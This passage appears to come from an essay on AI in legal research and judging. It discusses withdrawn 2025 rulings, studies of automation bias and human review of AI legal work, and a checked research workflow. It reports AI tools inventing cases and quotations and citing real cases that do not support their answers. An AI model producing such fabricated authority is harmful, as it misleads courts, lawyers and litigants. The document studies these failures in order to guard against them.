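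The duty would be fairer if it varied with what each person can do. Rule 11 already allows this, because an inquiry that is reasonable for someone without a lawyer may be unreasonable for a specialist. A court could expect a litigant without a lawyer to confirm that each case exists, read the page she relies on, and promptly withdraw a citation if someone shows that it is false. It could reserve penalties for those who ignore a warning or lie about what they did.

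Courts could also make the checking easier. When someone files a brief, a court's electronic filing system could look up each citation in a complete database and return a list of those it cannot match, before a judge or an opponent spends any time on them. The worker would still answer for what she filed, but she would have a fair chance to correct it.

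## Research that feeds a judge's decision

A lawyer can use a good argument whether it came from a colleague, a textbook or an AI system, provided she has checked it and will answer for it. But a court's judgment is binding because the person the state appointed to decide the case has decided it. If a judge in Rochester orders the sales manager to stay away from the rival firm for a year, the manager has to obey even if the judge misread *Post*, unless a court lifts the order.

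This gives an argument for drawing the line differently when the researcher works for a court:

1. A judgment binds the losing side even when it is wrong.
2. So its force depends on who decided the case, and by what process, as well as on whether the answer is right.
3. The law gives the power to decide to appointed judges.
4. If something else has in effect made the decision, the judgment lacks part of what makes it binding, even if the answer is correct.

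heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court* reports the official position in Germany that the constitution, the Basic Law, reserves judicial power for judges, so a human must always make the final decision and personally account for it. *AI in the Courtroom* reaches a similar conclusion from the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, read together with human dignity.

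The difficulty is in the words "in effect", because judges rarely work alone. Their clerks write research memos and often whole draft opinions, and the parties' lawyers supply most of the arguments. Nobody thinks a judgment is void because a clerk found the decisive case. The argument therefore has to allow help, from AI or anyone else, but it requires the judge to weigh the competing answers and reach one herself. A judge who signs a draft unread fails that test just as badly whether a clerk or a chatbot wrote it.

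This is stricter than what the law requires of lawyers. After *Mazur*, an English solicitor can take responsibility for hundreds of routine debt claims by reading a sample of them. A judge has to read every one of her judgments, because she has not decided a case if she hasn't read the judgment.

Written reasons don't prove that the judge made the decision herself. European courts treat reasons as part of a fair trial, and a judge has to address the arguments that could settle the outcome, but incorrect reasons can still meet the minimum duty. Reasons used to be fair evidence that someone had thought about the case, because writing them took thought, but a language model can now produce a paragraph answering each side's main point in seconds.

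### Does AI research weaken a ruling's authority?

Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, asks whether law that AI has written or substantially shaped would have the same authority as other law, and still be law in the full sense, even if the AI reasoned flawlessly. He calls this the "hard" problem, a term borrowed from the philosopher David Chalmers, who separated "easy" problems about the mind from the "hard" problem of conscious experience. Inaccuracy, bias and secrecy are easy problems in this sense because people can at least imagine what would fix them.

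Avery describes two kinds of argument against leaving a judge's decision to AI. The first is that law consists partly of people reasoning with each other. He imagines a woman contesting a fine in a small-claims court. An AI system might apply the rules to her statement perfectly, but a hearing is also supposed to give her somebody who will listen to her, answer her arguments and take responsibility for the result. The second is that judges need a first-person point of view to treat a reason as their own and be blamed for acting on it.

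A legal positivist, who thinks law is valid if the right body made it by the right procedure, would reply that who drafted a judgment doesn't affect its validity. Avery answers that this doesn't explain how law earns legitimacy with the people it governs. The distinction is fair, but it narrows his claim to one about legitimacy. The manager would still have to obey an AI-drafted order, even if she respected it less.

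In an earlier experiment, Avery had people read about a court ruling on the use of a public park. In one version the court relied on its own deliberation, in another it used AI to help with the research, and in a third AI did the research and drafting and the court only approved the result. The ruling's text was identical each time. Compared with the version where the court relied on its own deliberation, participants gave the ruling less moral authority when AI had researched and drafted it, and thought it less able to shape moral beliefs or reflect social norms. They also rated it lower when AI had helped only with the research, but by less.

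That last result matters most for legal research, but its cause is unclear. Participants may have suspected that AI research was more likely to be wrong, which was reasonable after years of headlines about invented cases. Keeping the wording identical doesn't rule this out, because a reader can't tell from a ruling's text what the research missed. If that is the explanation, the lost authority is an "easy" problem and may fade as the tools improve. Avery calls the evidence limited, since it comes from a few surveys of modest size. The result also gives courts a reason to hide their AI research, because they could lose respect by disclosing it.

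### Two rulings withdrawn in 2025

In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges issued and then had to withdraw rulings that their staff had prepared with AI. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew a decision in a securities suit against the drug company CorMedix. Judge Wingate withdrew a temporary restraining order in a Mississippi case brought by the Jackson Federation of Teachers, and explained the order in a letter to the federal courts' administrative office (Wingate, 2025).

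According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025), a law school intern in Judge Neals's office in New Jersey had used ChatGPT for legal research, and the decision contained case quotations that did not exist. Judge Henry Wingate's clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity as a drafting assistant, and the order referred to parties, allegations and quotations unrelated to the case. Neals's decision also got facts wrong. Senator Grassley, who inquired into both rulings, wrote to Neals repeating the defendants' complaint that the decision attributed two statements to them that nobody had alleged they made, including that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing".

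Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reports that both judges blamed a skipped review. Neals wrote in his letter that every draft opinion normally goes through several levels of review, including cite-checking tools, but that staff had mistakenly put an early draft on the court's public docket. Wingate gave a similar explanation, according to FedScoop. Neals's office had already banned generative AI for research and drafting, but he had told staff only orally.

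Neals has since put the ban in writing. Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft, with a printed copy of each cited case attached, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Printing the cases should expose an invented one, because there would be nothing to print, but it wouldn't reveal an allegation that belongs to another lawsuit. The second reviewer has to compare the draft with the parties' filings to catch that.

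These repairs all address accuracy. Under the legitimacy argument, it also matters whether each judge had reached his decision before the AI-assisted draft existed. If he had, and the draft only explained it badly, he could correct the explanation and keep the result. If the draft had helped form the decision, he would need to reconsider the case, even after someone had replaced every false quotation.

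### Why assistance may be no safer than delegation

Most legal scholars who write about AI in courts, in German and in English, agree that it should not replace judges. Many also conclude that it may assist them as long as a human judge stays involved, and they give three kinds of reason for this condition.

The technological reason for keeping a person in charge is that AI systems can malfunction, behave unpredictably or be hacked, and a person may notice when an output makes no sense. The legal reasons include liability, judicial independence and appointment, since letting a machine decide would give a core state power to something that doesn't represent the state. The psychological reason is that people feel more comfortable with a human in charge and want somebody to blame when things go wrong. Assistance also appeals as a middle option, much as shoppers offered three versions of a product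 tend to avoid the cheapest and the most expensive.

Critics of this compromise deny that assistance is automatically safer than delegation. They point partly to what Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see a weakness in an algorithm, add a person who is strong in that area, and assume that this fixes the problem. But the combination has problems of its own. A judge may read an AI system's output as if a colleague had reasoned it out, and so overlook mistakes that no colleague would make. She most wants help with the tasks she finds hardest, but she is also badly placed to check the AI on those tasks. And if she mainly reviews the AI's research, her own research skills may decline.

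The critics' best point is that a tool that "only assists" a judge can be introduced without a law permitting it or demands for proof that it works, because everyone counts the judge as the safeguard. A government that openly handed small claims to a machine would need such a law and face such demands. If the judge usually accepts what the tool produces, the parties get delegation without the protections that should come with it. *Artificial Intelligence in Court* (2018) warned early on that assistance could quietly transfer judges' decisions in this way.

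That point would hold even if the AI were excellent. In an experiment, GPT-5 applied a fixed rule more reliably than federal judges, which makes it harder to maintain, as some critics also do, that AI can't apply legal rules in any real sense. The critics' claim that assistance can do more harm than open delegation is unproven. Much of the evidence comes from aviation, driving and hospitals, and a judge usually has more time than a pilot, two opposing sides looking for her mistakes, and an appeals court above her.

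### A memo the judge reads first

The critics propose giving AI only separate, well-defined tasks that never needed a judge's skills, once someone has tested the tool on each task. Where the judge's and the AI's contributions are too entangled to separate, they say the legal system should decide openly whether a human or a machine does the task, even if that means excluding AI. AI help for judges comes in roughly six degrees, and the proposal clearly allows only the first two.

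| Kind of help | Example in the manager's case | What the AI chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Work before or after the decision | Registering her claim; anonymising the judgment | Nothing that affects the result |
| Organising | Transcribing the hearing; fetching decisions that meet the judge's criteria | Very little |
| Summarising | Reducing *Post* to a paragraph | Which facts and reasons to keep |
| Detecting | Finding similar cases | What counts as similar |
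| Answering a question about the case | Stating whether the clause binds her | A result the judge may adopt |
| Drafting | Writing the judgment | The result and the reasons |

Real systems can cover several rows. Avery mentions OLGA and Frauke, two German court systems that sort cases, extract facts and assemble draft judgments.

Suppose the manager's case reaches New York's Court of Appeals, which is free to settle how far *Post* extends. Before opening the briefs, one judge reads a memo by an AI system. The memo lists the decisions that cite *Post*, summarises *Post* without mentioning the pensions, and recommends the First Department's reading. She finds it convincing and writes an opinion agreeing with it in her own words. Every citation is correct, but nobody, including the judge, can tell what she would have thought if the summary had included the pensions.

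The proposal would rule out the memo's recommendation, and also its summary, which takes a side by leaving out the pensions. The list is harder to classify because it depends on how the judge worded her request. If she asked for every New York appellate decision that cites *Post*, with its court, date and outcome, she set the criteria and the AI only retrieved the cases. If she asked for "the most relevant decisions", the AI decided what was relevant.

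When the judge reads the AI's work may matter as much as which tasks she delegates. If she first reads *Post* and both briefs and writes down a provisional view with her reasons, she can then use the same AI memo to challenge that view. If the memo changes her mind, she can see what changed it. This would add little work in a case that could settle the law for the whole state, but a trial judge with a long list of routine motions may not find the time.

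Judges have always read clerks' memos before making up their minds, and a clerk can leave out the pensions too. The same precaution would help there. But an AI tool's slant could affect more judges, because a whole court system may buy one tool, while different judges have different clerks, whose slants partly cancel out. If that tool habitually gave the broad reading of *Post*, every judge in New York who used it would start from that reading, although no court had adopted it for the state.

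Judges have a protection that lawyers lack, because each side researches its brief separately. If the memo omits an important case, the party that case helps will probably have cited it. This protection is weaker when a party has no lawyer, and it disappears when the memo cites a case that neither side has mentioned. A judge who wants to rely on such a case can restore the protection by telling both sides about it and letting them respond.

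### Rules for judges and courts

The European Union's AI Act draws nearly the same line as the critics. Its high-risk list includes AI systems meant to help a judicial authority in "researching and interpreting facts and the law" and in applying the law to the facts. The Act's preamble excludes purely ancillary administrative work, such as anonymising judgments or communication between staff. The list doesn't mention research for a party's lawyer. The system that produced an AI memo on *Post* could therefore count as high-risk if a European judge had requested the memo and as ordinary if the manager's lawyer had.

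High-risk systems remain legal but carry duties on risk management, data quality, documentation, cybersecurity and human oversight. The duties for this category were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027.

Some research tools may fall outside this category. The Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task, and a vendor could claim that exemption for a tool that finds or summarises cases. The category also depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system. It clearly covers a research product sold to courts, but it fits less well when a clerk uses a general chatbot on her own initiative, as Wingate's clerk did with Perplexity.

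The Act requires an institution using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Banks (2026) concludes in *Judges-in-the-loop* that oversight is too big a task for the judges who use the tool to do alone. A judge can reject a bad summary in the case before her, but only an institution that tests the tool could discover whether it slants its summaries across thousands of cases. One proposal for government algorithms would require institutions to write a justification before using an algorithm, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to publish it for comment.

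Under the October 2025 guidance for judges in England and Wales, judges are personally responsible for whatever goes out in their name. The guidance advises against using AI for legal research, which it calls a poor way to find new information that the judge can't verify independently, but accepts that AI may be useful for reminding judges of material they would recognise as correct. Birss, who later wrote the main judgment in *Mazur*, used ChatGPT in much this way in 2023. According to Avery, he asked it to summarise an area of law, put the answer in a judgment and called the tool "jolly useful". He already knew what the paragraph should contain, so the AI saved him some typing without changing his view of the law. The guidance doesn't generally require judges to describe the research behind a judgment, so the parties may never know that AI contributed.

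A task force of the US federal courts issued interim guidance on July 31, 2025, eleven days after Wingate's faulty order. It allows judges and staff to use AI, warns them against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases, and tells them to verify AI output. Individual judges can set stricter rules, as Neals has. His written ban is easier to enforce than the oral one, but it will be hard to apply as legal databases build AI into ordinary searches. A clerk who types a question into Westlaw may get an AI-written answer above the list of cases and will probably read it before remembering the policy.

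## Whether human review catches the errors

Courts, bar authorities and legislators expect a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. Researchers have begun to test whether people do, mostly by giving law students AI help and grading their work. The students usually work faster and often better, but better work does not by itself show that they noticed the AI's mistakes.

### Automation bias and how to measure it

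*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's output without the scrutiny one would give other evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms, acting on wrong advice and overlooking problems that the system fails to flag. Both were known from aviation before current AI systems existed. A lawyer reviewing a memo for the Rochester sales manager might accept a false quotation, or fail to notice that *Frank* is missing.

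The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help the people who oversee them "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. They object that the rule puts the duty on the provider, although some causes of the bias lie with the reviewer or her employer. For example, a software company that displays a warning still can't stop a law firm from giving a junior lawyer six memos a day to review.

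Counting how often people accept wrong advice overstates the problem, because some of them would have made the same mistake alone. The stricter measure, usually called over-reliance, counts only the answers that the advice spoiled:

over-reliance rate = wrong AI answers accepted by people who would have been right alone ÷ all wrong AI answers on which people would have been right alone

A lawyer's score can rise with AI assistance even if her review catches none of the AI's errors. Suppose she would answer 80 of 100 questions correctly on her own, and an AI system answers 90 correctly. Of the ten it gets wrong, she would have got eight right. If she accepts all its answers, her score rises from 80 to 90, but her over-reliance rate is 100%. If she had accepted only its correct answers and kept her own eight, she would have scored 98.

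Nobody can observe what the same person would have done without the AI's advice, so some researchers compare people who had AI help with others who did not, separately for the questions the AI got right and wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) made this comparison on 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. One form of help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right. On those it got wrong, accuracy was 5.3 points higher with help, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper calls this pattern over-reliance and reports that people who saw the model's wrong answers adopted them more than half the time. But their accuracy on those questions did not fall below that of people working alone, possibly because few people would have answered them correctly without help.

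Other researchers record each person's own answer before showing the AI's. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people who switched to an AI answer mostly replaced a wrong answer with a right one, though a smaller number gave up a right answer for a wrong one. People got only slightly more than a third of the questions right alone, compared with 81.7% together with the AI systems, so switching usually helped. An experienced lawyer is likely to have more right answers to begin with, and so risks giving up more of them by switching.

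Both methods need an agreed right answer, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that many decisions under human oversight have none. For example, nobody can mark a judge's reading of *Post* as an error that an AI memo caused. Researchers could still measure the memo's influence by giving half of a group of judges a memo that favors the broad reading and the other half a memo that favors the narrow one, then comparing their decisions.

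### Default judgments in Los Angeles

The best evidence on legal review comes from court staff checking requests for default judgment, where nearly every question has a right answer. A court can enter a default judgment for the plaintiff when the defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, so the court's staff are often the only people looking for mistakes. They review as many as 30,000 requests a year and spend an average of four minutes on each.

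Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to companies that buy old debts. Of these cases, 4% had a major defect that should have prevented any judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller judgment, and 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have corrected before judgment.

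The researchers worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build an assistant that checks each file against seven legal requirements. For each requirement, the software retrieves the relevant pages, and GPT-4.1 picks out the important quotations and tables. The software then looks for those passages in the original file and discards any it cannot find. After this check, the model recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with an explanation linked to the remaining passages. This design guards against the kind of error GPT-5 has made when it supported a wrong citation with a sentence that was not on the page.

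The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Average accuracy per requirement rose from about 88% without the assistant to about 94% with it, a relative gain of 6.0%. The average time per requirement fell by 25.9%, from about 49 seconds to 37.

The table shows the results for 204 reviews in each group. The last two columns give the number of defects that the students caught.

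| Requirement | Accuracy: students alone | Accuracy: assistant alone | Accuracy: students with assistant | Defects caught alone | Defects caught with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment is proven and the claim is in time | 78% | 87% | 88% | 29 of 32 | 31 of 32 |
| Balance of the debt is proven | 86% | 94% | 95% | 11 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Debtor's address is proven | 85% | 89% | 92% | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
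| Every sale of the debt is proven | 88% | 92% | 93% | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | No defects | No defects |
| A sworn declaration supports the claim | 97% | 98% | 99% | No defects | No defects |

The students with the assistant caught 75 of 89 defects, compared with 67 for those without it, and six of the eight extra catches were on a single requirement. Most of the improvement came from fewer wrong rejections. The published figures imply that students with the assistant wrongly rejected a requirement about 76 times, compared with about 144 times for students working alone. The assistant therefore helped mainly by showing students evidence they had overlooked, such as a date on a bank statement deep in the file.

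About 7% of the assistant's recommendations were wrong. Worledge and colleagues report that students using the assistant caught most of these mistakes, but students working alone did slightly better on the same items. They found this over-reliance on the assistant in a few cases per requirement, and students gained more from accepting correct recommendations than they lost from over-reliance. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

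This is good news for human review, but some of the AI's mistakes were easy to catch. On the two requirements without defects, every wrong recommendation was a false alarm, and a student could dismiss it by finding the document the assistant had missed. It is harder to notice a problem when the assistant has reported none, and the trial had too few defects to measure that precisely.

The researchers say the citations made the recommendations easy to verify. Earlier studies support this view. Free-form explanations of an AI's answer have made people more likely to accept wrong answers, while explanations that let people check the evidence can reduce over-reliance. In the experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, highlighting the original text also helped more than a summary did. But every group in Los Angeles that received recommendations also received citations, so the trial didn't measure how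 much of the gain came from the citations.

Court staff might benefit more or less than the students did. They have a lot of room to improve, since they have four minutes per case and had rejected none of the 92 requests in one of the researchers' samples, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment. But staff in a hurry might accept recommendations without opening the cited pages, and months of mostly correct advice could make them less watchful. The researchers are planning a year-long study with the court that could measure the effect on staff.

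### The errors left in finished work

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) describes another trial, in which law students did six tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work, including writing a memo, drafting a contract and analyzing a complaint. It compared OpenAI's o1-preview, a general model that reasons before it answers, with Vincent AI, a specialist legal tool that retrieves sources first. Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025) reports that 127 students each did two tasks with each tool and two without AI. Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* gives the number of students as 137, but Clio sells Vincent, whereas Michigan is one of the two universities that ran the study.

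Both tools improved the quality of the work, and they raised productivity by 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reported an earlier trial in which GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

According to the working paper version of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, students using o1-preview handed in work with some hallucinations, while those using Vincent had about as many as students who used no AI. So the students' own checks did not catch everything that o1-preview made up.

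The Vincent result could mean that the tool fabricated less, or that it fabricated as much but made the fabrications easier to catch by linking to its sources. Counting errors only in the finished work can't show which explanation is right. A better test would also count the errors in each AI draft to show what share the students removed. Both tools date from 2024, and their makers gave the students free access but did not fund the research.

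Practicing lawyers describe errors that are likely to get past human review. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study based on interviews with public defenders, one participant had asked the AI tools from Westlaw and Lexis whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense. The tools answered along the lines that Missouri courts were split, and cited a real case for the conditions. According to the defender, reading the case shows that it does not support that answer.

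### When AI helps at the start and harms at the end

In the fall of 2025, four law professors at the University of Minnesota, Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz, ran a trial in which using AI did not weaken students' grasp of the law. They had registered the opposite prediction beforehand, reasoning that someone who has AI summarize a set of cases will understand them less well, and so do worse when she later applies them alone.

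About 100 second- and third-year students did four tasks in a row. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes them, quoting the paper:

1. **Synthesis:** Students had up to 75 minutes to combine five supplied sources into a memo setting out one legal rule. Half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rest used no AI.
2. **Comprehension:** They answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources.
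3. **Application:** They had up to 60 minutes to apply the rule to a new client's facts, without AI but with their own first memo to hand.
4. **Revision:** Everyone used Gemini to improve the second memo in 20 minutes.

Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports on students who used AI to synthesize legal sources. They were told to read the sources as well, check the AI's answer against them and ask it follow-up questions. Their synthesis memos were 50% to 70% better than the other students' and took less time. They did about as well as the other students on a comprehension test, then wrote better application memos, although nobody had AI for that task.

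Minnesota Law's summary suggests that early access to AI strengthened the students' independent reasoning. Schwarcz is more specific in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, saying that AI helped students understand the rule and that this understanding carried over. When the researchers controlled for the quality of the first memo, the later advantage disappeared.

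The students could consult their first memos during the application task, and those who had used AI may have done better simply because their memos were better. On the closed-book test, when they had only their understanding to rely on, they did no better than the others. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI-assisted synthesis did not harm comprehension over an afternoon, but weaker evidence that it improved the students' own reasoning. A reader's comment on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) adds that 75 minutes was too short for students without AI to absorb the sources fully. With a whole day, they might have caught up.

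In the revision task, students with weak drafts mostly improved them, but those with strong drafts often made them worse. Schwarcz suspects that AI subtly changed precise wording and that tired students with 20 minutes left did not notice. He adds that writers easily overlook ambiguity in their own text because they already know what they meant, but he calls all of this speculation.

Chance may explain some of the pattern. A memo that scores very well has usually had some luck with the grader, so its next score would tend to be lower even if nobody changed a word. Very weak memos would likewise tend to improve. Everyone used AI for the revision, so there was no comparison group to measure the size of this effect. Schwarcz's account is still plausible, and the kind of error it describes is hard for a reviewer to find. If AI changes "may be unenforceable" to "is unenforceable" in a memo about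 the sales manager, the citations remain correct and the sentence reads better.

### Judges and other professionals

All three trials used students. Schwarcz says he would like to test experienced lawyers, but he would need about 100 of them for three hours each and cannot afford it. He predicts that they would get more out of AI than students do, because much of a senior lawyer's job already consists of judging whether someone else's draft is good and what it lacks.

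In a much larger experiment, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026) worked with Pakistan's judiciary to randomly assign 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant that retrieves Pakistani judgments and statutes, and six lectures on using it and checking its answers. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The third, the control group, took only the general course.

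Courts with more judges in the fully trained group resolved more cases. The increase for the median district was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% of the average. Appeals fell slightly, and so did judges' use of the tool for open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify. The training seems to have taught judges to avoid some of the answers that are hardest to check, which may be more reliable than teaching them to spot every error.

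The experiment did not test whether judges notice when JudgeGPT is wrong. Appeals measure this only indirectly, because a losing party has to suspect a mistake and be able to afford a challenge. The researchers also had GPT compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the training. Its choice of the better opinion matched that of experienced Pakistani lawyers 70.6% of the time, nearly as often as the lawyers agreed with each other. But comparing opinions this way would not reveal missing precedents.

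Research on older software suggests that judges can resist its recommendations. In many American criminal courts, a program scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, finds that judges often override the scores. In the first randomized field trial, judges followed the recommendations about 70% of the time, and their decisions were no more or less accurate than those of judges who did not see the recommendations. The review concludes that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. One study found that the scores' influence declined over time.

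People do not always defer to machines, but overriding a recommendation does not necessarily correct an error. One study in the review found that some judges made better decisions than the algorithm, while others did worse, partly because they were too ready to jail people from out of state. Judges also have plenty of information about a case besides the risk score, whereas an AI research memo may be most of what a lawyer knows about the relevant law, which leaves her less basis for disagreeing with it.

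An experiment outside law suggests that experts can defer more to an AI system's errors than to a person's, depending on the direction of the error. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, which was labeled as coming from either a person or an AI system. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the right one if the label was AI than if it was a person. When the score was too lenient, the label made no clear difference.

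### Who checks without being made to

In most of these trials, the researchers told people to review the AI's work or trained them to do it. Lawyers and students using a chatbot on their own must decide for themselves whether to check. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students. More than half (52.6%) said they verified AI output only sometimes, although 81.6% knew that filing an invented case could lead to contempt proceedings. Most (71.1%) had no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

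Students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. The experience may have taught students to check, but careful students would find and report more fabricated citations even if it hadn't. Some students who said they had never seen one may have seen several without realizing it.

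The survey can't show which of these explanations is right, as its authors accept. The students were a convenience sample, answered only once, and described their own behavior. People tend to overstate habits they know they should have. A log of which cited cases each student opened would be much better evidence.

### The missing case

None of these studies tests well whether a reviewer would notice that *Frank* is missing. In Los Angeles, the law listed everything each file had to contain, so the assistant could report a missing document as easily as a wrong date. In Minnesota, the professors supplied all five sources. The trial of Vincent and o1-preview measured the quality of finished work and counted hallucinations, but a memo can omit *Frank* without containing a hallucination.

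Showing the evidence beside each claim seems to help reviewers more than any other feature, but it does not reveal what a memo has left out. Good citations might even make omissions harder to catch, because a lawyer who opens ten links and finds that all ten support the memo may trust it more. No experiment in this group measured that effect.

Testing whether reviewers notice missing cases would not be difficult. Researchers could take research memos that experts consider complete, remove a controlling case from half of them, and adjust the conclusions to match. Practicing lawyers would review the memos under a normal deadline, some with only the memo and its links and others with time to do their own search. The researchers would count how many lawyers found the missing case and how many raised a false alarm about a complete memo. Until someone runs this test, the evidence gives more support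 for trusting a careful reviewer to find wrong statements than to find omissions.

### Whether delegation weakens the skill that review needs

A lawyer is most likely to notice a missing case if she already knows the field, and lawyers have usually learned a field by researching it. If AI does the research, the next generation of reviewers may not acquire the knowledge they need for review. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) argues that habitual delegation of routine tasks "atrophies core competencies like legal reasoning", but it does not measure this effect.

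In the Minnesota trial, students who used AI understood the sources as well as those who did not, which is evidence against the fear that AI weakens understanding in the short term. The trial lasted about three hours, so it can't show whether skills fade or fail to develop over years. The paper warns that lawyers who delegate too much may never learn "to sit with a hard question". Schwarcz thinks there are still no data on the long-term effect. He bans AI for his first-year students because he believes they need to learn to question an answer before they can use AI well.

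A partner who has not run her own searches for ten years can often still tell when a junior's memo is missing something, because she read hundreds of cases when she was young. Schwarcz expects AI to do less damage to lawyers like her. A junior lawyer who delegates research from the first week may never acquire that skill, so the partner's experience is no guide to what will happen to the junior.

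Reviewing legal research done by AI could be good training. A junior lawyer who opens every cited case and reads enough to confirm its holding will read a lot of law, perhaps more than one who spends the morning on unproductive searches. But she will mostly read cases that the AI selected. She gets less practice in choosing search terms, following a line of cases that leads nowhere, or noticing when an answer has come too easily. She would need those skills to suspect that New York's Fourth Department had decided the question differently.

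Choi and colleagues found that where GPT-4 improved students' work at all, it helped the weakest students most, and in Minnesota the weakest drafts gained most from revision. A firm therefore has good reason to give AI to its least experienced lawyers, who are also the least able to tell when it is wrong. The immediate improvement in their work is easy to see, but if they are slower to become good reviewers, the firm may not find out until they are partners approving memos.

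## Building a research workflow with human checkpoints

Reviewers catch false statements more reliably than missing authorities, so a research workflow needs a separate check for each. It should also specify in advance which problems require reopening a question, so that a busy lawyer doesn't have to decide each time whether something looks wrong enough to stop.

In the table below, "the lawyer" is the person who is accountable for the memo. The mechanical checks come before the close reading so that she doesn't spend an hour looking for a case that doesn't exist.

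| Step | Who does it | Check that follows | Who checks | Record kept | What sends it back to the lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question, choosing the jurisdiction | Lawyer | Compare the question with the contract and the client's account | Colleague | The question, the facts it assumes, its limits | A source depends on a fact nobody asked the client about |
| Finding sources | Research agent | Separate search for contrary decisions | Lawyer | Both lists, and every search that found nothing | Little overlap between the lists, or a source the agent could not open |
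| Checking that they are good law | Citator | Open each later decision it flags | Lawyer | Citator report with its date | Negative treatment, or a case the citator does not cover |
| Checking citations and quotations | Software | Look for unmatched items in a second database | Librarian or junior lawyer | Report of matches and mismatches | A citation nobody can find, which reopens the whole draft |
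| Organising dates, outcomes and facts | AI | Compare entries with the judgments | Junior lawyer | Quotation and page for each entry | An error, or "not stated" where the fact matters |
| Reading the sources relied on | Lawyer | Second reading of the decisive case | Colleague | The holding in the lawyer's own words, with pages | The two readers disagree |
| Applying the law to the facts | Lawyer | Argue the other side | Colleague | Reasons for preferring one reading | An argument she cannot answer |
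| Writing | Lawyer, with AI help on wording | Compare versions and repeat the citation check | Lawyer | The last version before AI edits, and the final one | A change in how firmly a sentence makes its point |
| Signing | Named lawyer | Confirm that the earlier checks are complete | The same lawyer | Name, date and tools used | Any unresolved item |

Many lawyers have no colleague to ask. They can ask an AI system for the strongest opposing argument and reread the decisive case the next morning, though neither is as good as asking a person who knows the field.

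### One memo from question to signature

The Rochester sales manager's lawyer starts by writing the question herself: can an employer in Rochester enforce a one-year non-compete against a salesperson it dismissed because it was closing her product line? She tells the agent to look for New York statutes and appellate decisions up to today's date, and to return a list instead of an answer. For each decision, she wants the court, the date, the outcome and the exact words about dismissal. She doesn't say which answer the manager hopes for, because that could slant the search.

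While the agent works, the lawyer runs her own search for decisions that enforced non-competes after a dismissal without cause. She should finish it before opening the agent's list. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman warn in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that seeing any single answer, even a random one, can anchor a person's thinking.

Her search also has to be free of AI, which a person can use by accident. In the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), where "UK" stands for an anonymous appellant, an immigration adviser had cited a nonexistent Court of Appeal case called *Horleston*. He was certain he had not used ChatGPT, and his best guess was that he had accidentally clicked "AI Mode" in a Google search. When the judges tried Google's AI themselves, it named different judges for the imaginary case depending on how they worded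 the question. The manager's lawyer should therefore search a legal database with any AI answers switched off, and note which tools she used.

If her search finds a Fourth Department decision that the agent missed, she should add it to the list and find out why it was missed, because the agent may have missed others for the same reason. For example, if the court wrote "involuntary termination" and the agent searched for "dismissed", she should have the agent search again using the court's words.

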